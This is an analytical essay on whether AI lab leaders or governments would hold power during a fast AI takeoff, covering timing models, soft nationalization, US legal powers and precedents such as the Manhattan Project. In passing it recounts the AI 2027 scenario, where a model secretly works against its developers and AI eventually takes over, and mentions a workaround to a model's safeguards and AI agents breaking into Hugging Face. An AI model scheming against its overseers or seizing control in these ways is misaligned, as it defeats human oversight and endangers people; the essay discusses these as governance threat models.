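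The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 are a counterexample, since Washington acted quickly against a single model. They show that how long a government takes depends on what it is trying to do. Officials may need only days or weeks to block something using a power they already have, but few governments know enough to decide what a lab should train and check that it obeys.

Governments may also learn to respond faster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a slower takeoff would give institutions earlier warning and let them use AI to make sense of events. But these advantages would be smallest if progress is fast. If takeoff comes in 2027, most governments will barely have begun to use such tools.

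### Saying no inside a lab

The formal checks on lab leaders, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, mostly cover the release of models. In a fast takeoff, however, the most important use of a model is in the lab's own research, which doesn't require releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz says Christiano also wants a pause, but a single director cannot order it.

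Employees may be a stronger check, because a lab can't build models without them. OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring Altman back, and they could use it against a leader too. But they have it only as long as the lab needs them. Lifland and colleagues expect AI researchers in 2027 so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. At that point, a strike by the human researchers would put little pressure on the chief executive.

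One objection is that hardly anyone runs a lab alone. Amodei's co-founders can outvote him. Investors and suppliers of computing power can threaten to withdraw. Even a leader nobody can remove relies on managers for information, and they may not pass on what they know. The idea that one person controls the lab fits Musk's xAI much better than Anthropic today. Automation would make it more accurate for every lab, but Anthropic's co-founders would still have their votes and the company would still need chips.

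### Values that are hard to take out again

A lab chooses how honest and obedient its models should be and what they should refuse to do. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* compares labs in a fast transition to an employer who picks the future workforce for all of humanity. Suppose a general tells an AI to set up a regiment loyal only to him. One model obeys because nothing in its rules forbids it, while another, trained differently, refuses and reports him. In 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering from a coup, and the coup failed. If AI replaces such soldiers, the lab that trained it will have partly decided in advance whether it refuses.

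Competition may wash these choices out. If customers dislike a model that refuses too much, they will buy another one, and the lab will change its model or lose money. Users can also get around a model's values by rewording requests, splitting up tasks or retraining the model. Forethought accepts that these pressures considerably narrow what a lab can choose, but gives several reasons why they leave room:

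- Only a few labs lead the field, and at the crucial moment there may be only one. In a fast takeoff, the market may not have time to punish small differences.
- Competition doesn't test how a model behaves in very rare situations. No company loses customers this year because its model would behave badly in a constitutional crisis.
- Early models influence later ones. They shape what the public expects from AI, and they help to build their successors.

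The last reason is the most speculative, and it matters most for whether the decisions can be reversed. Labs have so far replaced their models every few months, and a lab that dislikes a model's character can train the next one differently.

Two other problems weaken the link between the leader's values and the model's. *AI 2027* explains that a company can write down how its model should behave and train it accordingly, but can't check whether the training worked. And once AI becomes powerful enough to threaten a government, that government will have views about the AI's character. Forethought expects, for instance, that the US government would not tolerate a model that might try to overthrow it. A lab leader will therefore probably have the most freedom on questions that officials haven't thought about yet.

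### A timing model

A simple model shows how the length of the window and the slowness of states combine. Let W be the length of the decision window. Let d be the state's reaction delay, the time it needs to notice a development, decide what to do and enforce its decision. If it takes three months to notice, two to decide and four to enforce, d is nine months. The lab leader makes the decisions until then, and the head of government makes them afterwards. If the decisive choices fall evenly across the window, the state's weight is

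p = 1 − d/W

or zero if d is longer than W. The outcome is

Y = (1 − p)L + pG

where L and G are again a characteristic such as caution in the lab leader and the head of government. This is the earlier variance formula with leverages of 1 − p and p, and with luck left out. If L and G are independent and have the same spread, the lab leader's share of the variance attributable to the two is

(1 − p)² / [(1 − p)² + p²]

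With a reaction delay of nine months, the results are as follows.

| Decision window | State's weight (p) | Lab leader's share | Head of government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months or less | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 90% | 10% |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 months | 0.75 | 10% | 90% |

These numbers are only illustrative. The lab leader's share depends only on the ratio of d to W, and because the formula squares the weights, a moderate change in that ratio can change who has the larger share. If the window is 12 months, a state that cuts its delay from nine months to three reduces the lab leader's share from 90% to 10%.

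METR would not be surprised by a pace at Anthropic anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and that range is wide enough to produce such a reversal. If the decisive stretch of progress would have taken 36 months at the old pace, it takes about 28 months at 1.3 times that pace, and the lab leader's share is 19%. The share is 50% at twice the old pace and 90% at three times.

The model also rests on assumptions that may be badly wrong, including that the state does nothing until the window opens. A law already in force, or a team of inspectors already inside the lab, could shorten the delay by months.

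Another assumption is that the decisive choices are spread evenly over time. If half of them are made in the first nine months of a 36-month window, the lab leader's share is 50% instead of 10%. If 80% of them are made in the last three months of a 12-month window, the lab leader's share is only 6% instead of 90%. Either is possible, because decisions about a model's values tend to come early, while a decision about whether to put AI in charge of an army might come late.

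Each side also anticipates the other. A lab leader who expects the government to step in may already do what officials want, so the head of government influences the outcome before issuing any order. Or the lab leader may hurry to finish the system before the government acts. Either way, L and G are no longer independent.

The spread among plausible heads of government may also differ from the spread among plausible lab leaders. If it is half as large, the lab leader's share rises from 50% to 80% for the 18-month window and from 10% to 31% for the 36-month one.

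Finally, control rarely passes from a lab to a state suddenly. Both are likely to have a say for some time, as they do in *AI 2027*.

### Who holds power in *AI 2027*?

The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In February 2027 it shows its latest model to the US government, because the executive branch is by then almost the only actor that can stop the company. Some officials consider nationalizing OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who come from the tech industry, talk him out of it.

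By September, a model called Agent-4 is doing most of OpenBrain's research, and the company's researchers find signs that it is working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after the staff protest. The researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of more safety training and monitoring, with almost no loss of speed.

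At this point Kokotajlo and colleagues give the story two endings, one in which the committee carries on and AI eventually kills everyone, and one in which it slows down and humans keep control. So even in a very fast takeoff, the committee makes the decision, rather than the lab leader or the president alone. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that if the AI does what its makers want, power by default goes to a few dozen people at most, whom he described as "tech oligarchs and US executive branch members".

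The scenario is a good test of the timing model. Nine months pass between the first AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in March, and superintelligence, in December. The state joins the management in the seventh month, so under the model the lab leader would account for about 92% of the variance. But the decisive choice also comes in the seventh month, just after officials have joined the committee. They join in time partly because OpenBrain has been briefing them since before the nine months began.

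The outcome also depends on who the decision-makers are. The evidence about Agent-4 is ambiguous, so plausible committee members could vote either way, and the chief executive influences what they vote on by proposing a compromise. AI 2027 is fiction, although about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people informed it. It shows what well-informed people found plausible in 2025, and it acknowledges that events could go up to five times slower or faster.

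### A plan to lengthen the window

The AI Futures Project also wrote the July 2026 plan to delay superintelligence to 2040. The plan is a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively.

The plan relies on the major powers agreeing to a slowdown that the US and China can verify. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly, so that no single lab or state gets too far ahead. Labs would have to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo told Axios that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework".

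The timing model treats the window, W, as fixed, but the plan is meant to change it. With a reaction delay of nine months and a window of ten years, the lab leader's share falls below 1%. People who expect very fast progress may therefore conclude that governments should act before lab leaders do, rather than that lab leaders will decide everything.

States would have to agree on the slowdown in the short time available, but they react slowly. Lifland and colleagues know that their audience may not listen. They have become more urgent since METR's report, and now want the whole industry to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards, which would leave the first step to the lab leaders.

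### Where effort has most effect

Forethought argues that even if lab leaders have the most power on short timelines, those are not clearly the timelines on which people trying to improve the outcome can have the most effect. A lab leader can have enormous power in 2027 and be almost impossible for anyone else to influence by then.

In a note, Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a handful of people with extreme power. It also estimates that the future would be 55–90% better in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by 2045.

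Suppose someone could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035. To do as much good if it came in 2027, they would have to reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well achieve this larger reduction, because they can start at once and few others are doing the work. It thinks donors can probably do more good in the 2035 case, because new organizations need time before they can spend large sums well.

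Forethought favours timelines of more than ten years for work that would improve a future without an AI takeover. An example is preventing AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of human supporters. Such work helps only if AI itself doesn't take over, and Forethought thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has more time.

Forethought calls its note rough, and the percentages depend heavily on how bad one thinks concentrated power and authoritarian influence would be. The note deliberately leaves out how likely each timeline is. It was published in January 2026, ten months before METR's report. Someone who has since doubled their estimate of the chance of automation by 2027 should also double the weight they give to whatever can still be done by then.

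## Why would states take control as AI grows more powerful?

The timing model treats a state's reaction delay as fixed. People who expect states to take over think the delay will shrink as AI becomes more powerful, because officials will react faster to a system that could shut down a power grid or win a war than to a chatbot. On this view, governments have left the labs alone because little seemed to be at stake for national security, and they will step in when that changes.

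### Force, territory and supplies

Every AI lab has its staff and data centres in some country, and that country's government can arrest people, search offices and cut off the electricity. The philosopher Will MacAskill uses this fact in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) to compare who might come to rule the world by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He considers an extreme case in which the first developer quickly goes on to build superintelligence, automates almost the whole economy, raises its own army and disarms every other power without bloodshed.

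The developer could be a company, a single government or a group of governments. MacAskill thinks a company is the least likely of the three to get that far, because its own government starts with far more military power, can monitor it, and can take it over by force once the danger is clear. If a government runs the project itself, only other countries could restrain it, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

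This argument shows only that a company would face an obstacle that governments don't, not that it would fail. The obstacle disappears if the government isn't watching or doesn't understand what it sees. MacAskill adds that a developer gains more power over everyone else if progress is fast, lasts a long time and needs little help from outsiders.

AI labs currently depend heavily on governments and other companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists government support for chips, power, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips, so the supply depends on more than one government. Labs also rely on cloud companies, which may contact officials without asking the lab. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted the US government to a way around the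 safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the government restricted the model. A government can therefore put pressure on a lab through its suppliers.

### When AI becomes a security matter

Labs have supplied some of the best arguments for state control. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that does this has accepted the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too dangerous to sell like ordinary products. In June 2026 there were reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Once spies or soldiers depend on a model, their government will want guaranteed access to it and a way to override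 the company's restrictions.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that several lab leaders have made. He says that Nvidia's chips also run video games and medical scanners, and that he recommends them to his family. Huang has a commercial interest in this view, but he has a point. Officials who hear lab leaders describe AI as a weapon are more likely to treat it as one, in China as well as in the US.

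A state that has decided to act may not need a new law. Suppose two officials visit each frontier lab and say that their superiors would like to follow its progress informally, to avoid a fight in Congress. The lab's leader could legally refuse, but that would be unwise because the same government grants permits, buys models and can open investigations. So the officials return every month, see each new model before its release, and begin to make suggestions. If a model with decisive capabilities arrives two years later, the government already has people who know the lab, and may react in weeks instead of months.

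Something similar may already be happening. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects to get early access to advanced models and to be consulted continuously around major launches, whether or not any law requires it.

Informal pressure works best when the lab gives up little by complying. A lab leader who will show officials a model a few weeks early may still refuse to stop a training run if three rivals would continue theirs. Anthropic refused to give in to the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons even though it knew how much the government could hurt it. Officials also may not know what to ask for if they see only what the lab chooses to show them.

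### Control without ownership

Nationalization means that a state takes ownership or direct command of a company. In soft nationalization, the company stays privately owned, but the state gradually gains control through rules, contracts, access and pressure. The Cairo Review describes three stages that would probably come before a full takeover. The last column of the table adds what the lab leader would probably still control at each stage.

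| Stage | What the state gains | What the lab leader still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on large computing clusters, test results and incidents | Nearly everything, with officials watching |
| Conditional permission | A say over risky training runs and releases, and over who may use the models | Most research and ordinary products |
| Operational integration | Secret versions of models, secure sites and first claim on computing power | Commercial work that doesn't conflict with the state's needs |
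| Ownership | Direct command | Whatever officials delegate |

In mid-2026 the US was mostly at the first stage. An executive order in June invited labs to give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release, for secret testing. Labs can decline, and they don't need a licence to release a model. The restrictions on Fable 5 belonged to the second stage, but officials seem to have improvised them.

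A state can also loosen its control as AI grows more powerful. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. AI had become more capable by January 2025, but the government was left with less formal insight into the labs because a new president took office and revoked the order.

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

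- A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if the lab itself calls general release unsafe.
- Officials learn of a major advance too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough, or appears to have put frontier models to military use in a way that threatens the American lead.

Even then, it predicts that the labs will end up like arms manufacturers rather than government departments. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how tightly the US government controls companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. The government is their main customer, so they can't easily refuse it. It places its own employees in their factories, decides which of their staff may see classified information, and can block foreign investors. But AI labs have many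 other customers, so the Pentagon could not bankrupt one by taking its business elsewhere.

Taking ownership would be much harder. It would raise disputes over compensation, liability, patents, competition law and the constitution, and buying Anthropic alone at its value on the day it listed would cost about $2 trillion. These obstacles would seem decisive to a government that regards AI as an important industry, but much smaller to a president who believes that a company in California or China is six months from being able to disarm the US. So people who disagree about nationalization often disagree mainly about how frightened officials will become.

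The ladder also shows a weakness in the timing model, which gives the state the same weight, p, in every decision. A government at the second stage might have nearly complete control over who can use an AI model for hacking, but almost none over the values the lab trains into it.

### American legal tools

A president who wanted to move quickly would probably start with laws already in force. None of them covers everything a lab does.

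The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Biden also used it to demand the safety reports. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president might be able to go much further, because the act also covers the distribution of essential supplies. If officials directed enough computing power to a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the effect would resemble nationalization. She notes that the act's text seems to allow this, but that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It is also unclear whether the government could order a lab to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

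Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They also apply inside the US, since showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Labs employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule could immediately disrupt the labs' work. But export controls only determine who may receive a technology, so officials can't use them to choose what a lab trains or how its American staff use the model in the US. The controls also generally don't cover material that is already public.

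The Pentagon can also designate a supplier as a supply-chain risk, which excludes it from certain defence contracts and can force other contractors to stop using its products in that work. Congress created this power mainly to prevent sabotage by foreign adversaries, so an American lab that has only refused some uses of its model would have good grounds to challenge the designation in court. The threat of designation may frighten a lab's customers, but if the Pentagon carries it out, the armed forces lose the model and the government gains no control over it.

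Secrecy orders give the government limited power over AI research. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep an invention secret when someone applies for a patent on it, but labs protect their most valuable methods by keeping them secret, so there is often no application to suppress. The government can also classify information, but normally only if it owns or controls the information or if someone produced it on the government's behalf. A lab that takes on secret government work therefore exposes more of its research to classification than one that sells only to the public.

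A president who goes beyond the law may lose in court. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. But in a fast takeoff, eight weeks in command of a lab might be long enough to make a decision that no court could reverse.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a state takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the US would form a coalition with other democracies.

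In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. The political forecasts had been much less accurate. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and no coalition had formed. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened export controls instead of tightening them.

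The government moved closer to the labs in the following weeks, with the June order and the restrictions on Fable 5. President Trump also showed interest in public ownership stakes in leading labs, after his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Aschenbrenner had expected that a first frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince Washington that it needed a government AI project. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to this when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but four months later Anthropic was still a commercial company, selling its shares on the stock market.

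His deadline has not passed. He wrote that the project needn't involve literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. If defence contracts count, the forecast could come true with little change in who makes the decisions. A better test would be whether an official can stop or redirect a frontier training run against the lab leader's wishes. The June order gives officials no such power.

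So far, Aschenbrenner seems to have been right that more capable AI would get more attention from the security services. But he underestimated how long they might be satisfied with access to the models while companies kept building them.

### Late, inexpert and dependent

Aschenbrenner expects the government to act very late. He compares AI to Covid in early 2020, when the US went within weeks from near indifference to shutting down the country and spending more than 10% of its annual economic output. Covid shows that a slow state can suddenly move fast, but by then everyone could see the danger, and the main responses were to spend money and tell people to stay at home. Rapid progress inside an AI lab is harder to see than full hospitals, and officials who wanted to take charge of the research would need to understand it.

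Better reporting could at least help people notice a danger sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could carry warnings from a lab's technical staff, but it would not help a president who doesn't believe the warning or whose advisers disagree about what to do.

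The lack of expertise is harder to fix. Bostrom argues that ordinary regulation cannot keep up with a fast takeoff, just as nobody can run a military campaign by issuing regulations, because someone has to make judgments as the situation changes. He thinks faster progress makes the result depend more on who holds the key posts, what they value and how capable they are. This supports the idea that character matters, but those people could just as well be government officials rather than lab leaders. Bostrom suggests that a lab might meet regularly with a government task force, or have government representatives working inside it.

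Closer contact can also make a government more dependent on the lab. Officials may need the lab's researchers to explain a model, and the lab's models to analyze their explanation. The Cairo Review says Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations. The engineers may help the agency understand the company better, but if the agency relies on them, it also has a reason to avoid a confrontation with Anthropic.

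Finally, a lab with a large enough lead might escape state control. Aschenbrenner thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government without the help of the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The lab would have to hide its lead until it could protect its data centres and power supply, which would be hard while it still buys electricity from a grid that the government can switch off. A lab leader with a secret lead might do better to make officials rich, grateful or dependent than to fight them.

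### Do technology companies rival states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, has argued since 2021 that the largest technology companies already rival states. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he says a handful of them have enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from governments. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) says these companies set the rules in digital space much as governments do in physical territory.

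Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that "the smart money would be on states". Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints the core of his case. After a terrorist attack or a financial crisis, people turn to their government, not the head of Apple. Companies have limited liability and other legal privileges because governments granted them. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. Only states can legitimately use force. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* adds that a government can limit or break up a company, but a company can't do this to a government.

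Bremmer's best example comes from the war in Ukraine. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Musk's SpaceX supplied Starlink satellite internet, which helped keep Ukraine connected. Musk later refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, because he feared escalation. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind.

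Walt could answer that Washington had the legal power to compel an American company and didn't use it. Even if that is true, Musk's decision kept the ships safe that day. Walt mostly describes what states can do when they are determined, and Bremmer describes what happens when they aren't. For AI, Bremmer's argument is stronger if a single decision settles the outcome, while Walt's is stronger if the outcome stays open for years, because a government that has been ignored once can later pass a law or negotiate a contract.

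By 2025 Bremmer had changed his view. States had fought back with export bans, subsidies and trade barriers, and companies could no longer stay out of rivalries between states. Some technology leaders had responded by trying to take over the state. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump return to office, and received sweeping authority over the federal government while keeping control of his companies. Bremmer now expects a mixture of corporate and state power in the US and tight state control in China.

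If he is right, it makes less sense to compare lab leaders with heads of government as if they were independent. A lab leader who helps choose a president or advises one affects both L and G in the variance formula. But this influence can be fragile. Musk left the government in the spring of 2025 and fell out with Trump within days, and Trump publicly threatened the federal contracts of Musk's companies.

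The legal scholar Anu Bradford takes a position between Bremmer and Walt. She thinks AI is giving large companies unprecedented power, but that states have the tools to regulate them. On frontier AI, the two sides disagree about whether states will use those tools in time.

### Private companies or one national project?

Those who expect more state involvement disagree about what form it should take. Bostrom wants AGI development to stay in companies under government regulation, with shares that people and governments all over the world can buy, which he calls open global investment. In one version, a single company leads, and any one country might own up to about 20% of it. The US government could still forbid dangerous products, or halt development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise, ideally through laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company or impose special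 taxes on it.

Bostrom argues that a national project is less democratic than it sounds. The US has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would leave out the other 95.8%. He compares such a project with stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership today is 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are extremely high, and the comparison doesn't show whether small shareholders would have any real influence.

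Anthropic's stock market listing spread profits much more widely than power. Bostrom's own example also allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes each and would give some of those shares to founders, although he says voting rights should ideally be widely distributed.

His other main argument is that foreign governments with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it, and that rich and powerful shareholders would resist expropriation. Power would also be split between a company and a government, each able to check the other. The company could discourage a seizure by placing data centres in several countries. It could even install switches that shut down its American data centres unless enough foreign governments kept sending a signal.

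Such protections could backfire. A government's promise not to take over a company is most valuable to investors when the government might have the best reason to break it. The US government also seems very unlikely to let foreign governments switch off computers it regards as vital to its defence. Bostrom accepts that AGI companies may be more vulnerable to expropriation than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while people blame them for lost jobs.

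Aschenbrenner argues for a central government project first on security grounds. He doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese effort to steal its models, and thinks only the government can vet the staff and guard the data centres well enough. A single project could also delay a training run for safety, whereas competing labs might all race ahead. He trusts courts, elections and a military chain of command more than the boards of AI companies, one of which, OpenAI's, failed its first real test when it tried to dismiss Altman.

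MacAskill, at Forethought, reaches a partly similar conclusion by considering the risk of dictatorship. If the first AGI project might turn into a world government, he would prefer several democracies to run it together, under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate. Moving from one ruler to an electorate of a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. He therefore cares most about preventing rule by one person. With several governments in charge, the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. MacAskill holds these views weakly and says they would have to be weighed against many other considerations.

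Merging the labs wouldn't by itself make them secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a project built from existing components might contain Chinese devices for spying or sabotage, and that moving the supply chains to the US would take years. A merger wouldn't guarantee caution either. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to win a race, and its leaders might ignore bad news about safety for the same reason that companies do.

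Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralize development, but thinks a badly designed project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who objected on safety grounds would have a protected way to get the dispute resolved. Without such checks, centralization would replace several competing lab leaders with a single project chief who answers to the president.

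## How did states take control of earlier strategic technologies?

People who expect a government takeover of AI often cite as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under a single chief who answered to the president. Other cases turned out differently. The table compares the bomb with four other technologies and with the East India Company, a private company that ruled much of India with its own army.

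| Case | Who developed it | What prompted the state | How long it took | Form of control | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (US) | University physicists, then state-funded labs and contractors | Fear of a German bomb | Over three and a half years from the news of fission to full commitment | State ownership of plants and bomb material | Yes for weapons, but private power stations from 1954 |
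| Railways (US) | Private companies | Wartime congestion | Almost nine months after the US entered the First World War | State operation, with rent for the owners | No, ended in March 1920 |
| Radio (US) | Private companies, amateurs and the Navy | Entry into the same war | About a day | The Navy ran or closed the stations | No, ended by March 1920 |
| Cryptography (US) | Spy agencies, then universities and companies | Fear of losing the ability to eavesdrop | About seven years of attempts in the 1990s | Export limits and a proposed back door | No, mostly abandoned in 2000 |
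| Recombinant DNA (US) | University biologists | A warning from the biologists | Two years | Safety rules tied to research grants | Partly, in a looser form |
| Company rule in India (Britain) | A chartered trading company | The rebellion of 1857 | 15 months after the rebellion began, 85 years after the first major law | Direct rule by the Crown | Yes, until independence in 1947 |

### One investor for the bomb

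The US government paid for almost all of the work on the atomic bomb, so it never had to take the bomb away from a company. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes three stages. For about half a year after the news of nuclear fission broke in January 1939, the government took no serious action. Then the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt, and over the next three years the government spent just $15 million. It committed fully in September 1942 and spent more than 100 times as much over the following three years. The total was $1.83 billion, or about 0.75% of one year's economic output.

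Most of the delay came after the president had heard about the danger. Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's uranium committee, received a British report on how to build an atomic bomb and filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew to the US to find out why nobody had replied, and then helped get the work moving.

The government wanted to control people as well as industrial plants. A memo in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* shows that shortly before the Manhattan Project began, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, discussed putting "practically every physicist in the country" under government control but thought it was too early.

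The main motive for building the atomic bomb was fear that Germany would get it first. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known this. Ord thinks the race was still reasonable given what the scientists knew. A state may take control of AI out of a similarly mistaken fear of China, and it would have the same powers as if the fear were justified.

On 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Harry Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*. It gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of the material for bombs, and created a five-member civilian commission to run the programme. Since the government already owned the plants, the main dispute had been over whether civilians or soldiers should manage them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened nuclear power to licensed companies, but the government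 still owned the nuclear material.

The law was thorough, but the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (2018) that it settled nothing about the use of atomic weapons.

The US also couldn't keep the technology to itself for long, even though it controlled its own programme. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949, and Ord reports estimates that spying saved it one to two years. He thinks even an AI lab as secure as Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's secret weapons laboratory, would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. So even a government that controlled every lab on its territory might have little time before a rival caught up.

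### From secrecy to petitions

At first, a few physicists had real power over events. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also persuaded another physicist to hold back a paper on what turned out to be plutonium. This secrecy may not have made a difference, because Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

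The scientists had much less influence over how the government used the bomb. Roosevelt reserved policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to suggest any. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory did so anyway in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade other countries to trust the US in an agreement to ban such weapons. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

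The Franck Report also argued that the US should wait even if an agreement on international control was unlikely, because using the bomb would start an arms race and waiting would let the US extend its lead. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was about right.

But the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the US should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Military censors inked out parts of the scientists' report and changed the wording where it asked that the decision not be left to "military tacticians alone".

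The scientists also disagreed with each other. A panel of four, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, but reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they did recommend telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used.

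On 17 July, Szilard and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). It asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held the petition until August, and that an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Ord says it went through the incoming secretary of state instead, but in both accounts the president never saw it. Ord adds that Groves later fired many of the signers.

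Access to the president wasn't enough to change policy either. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, hoping to prevent an arms race. By Ord's account, he convinced Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, rejected the idea.

Even under full state control, the scientists still made one potentially decisive judgment. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might set the whole atmosphere on fire. A few colleagues did the calculations in secret and decided that it couldn't happen. They were right, but no outsider checked their work, and they wanted the bomb to succeed. Scientists at Los Alamos later seriously misjudged a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with three times the expected force when the US tested it in 1954. A government that took over an AI lab would probably depend on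 the lab's technical staff in the same way.

### Were Groves, Oppenheimer, Roosevelt and Truman replaceable?

Greenstein's test is whether someone else who might realistically have held the post would have done the same. Groves can be roughly compared with Briggs, whose committee had achieved little in three years. The army put Groves in charge on 17 September 1942. By early October he had secured the main site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and brought in the chemical company DuPont, according to AIP's *Manhattan Project*. Robert Norris's biography, which Mahncke (2003) reviewed in *Racing for the Bomb*, calls him the project's "indispensable man". An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is titled *General Groves invented the atomic bomb, not Oppenheimer* (2026).

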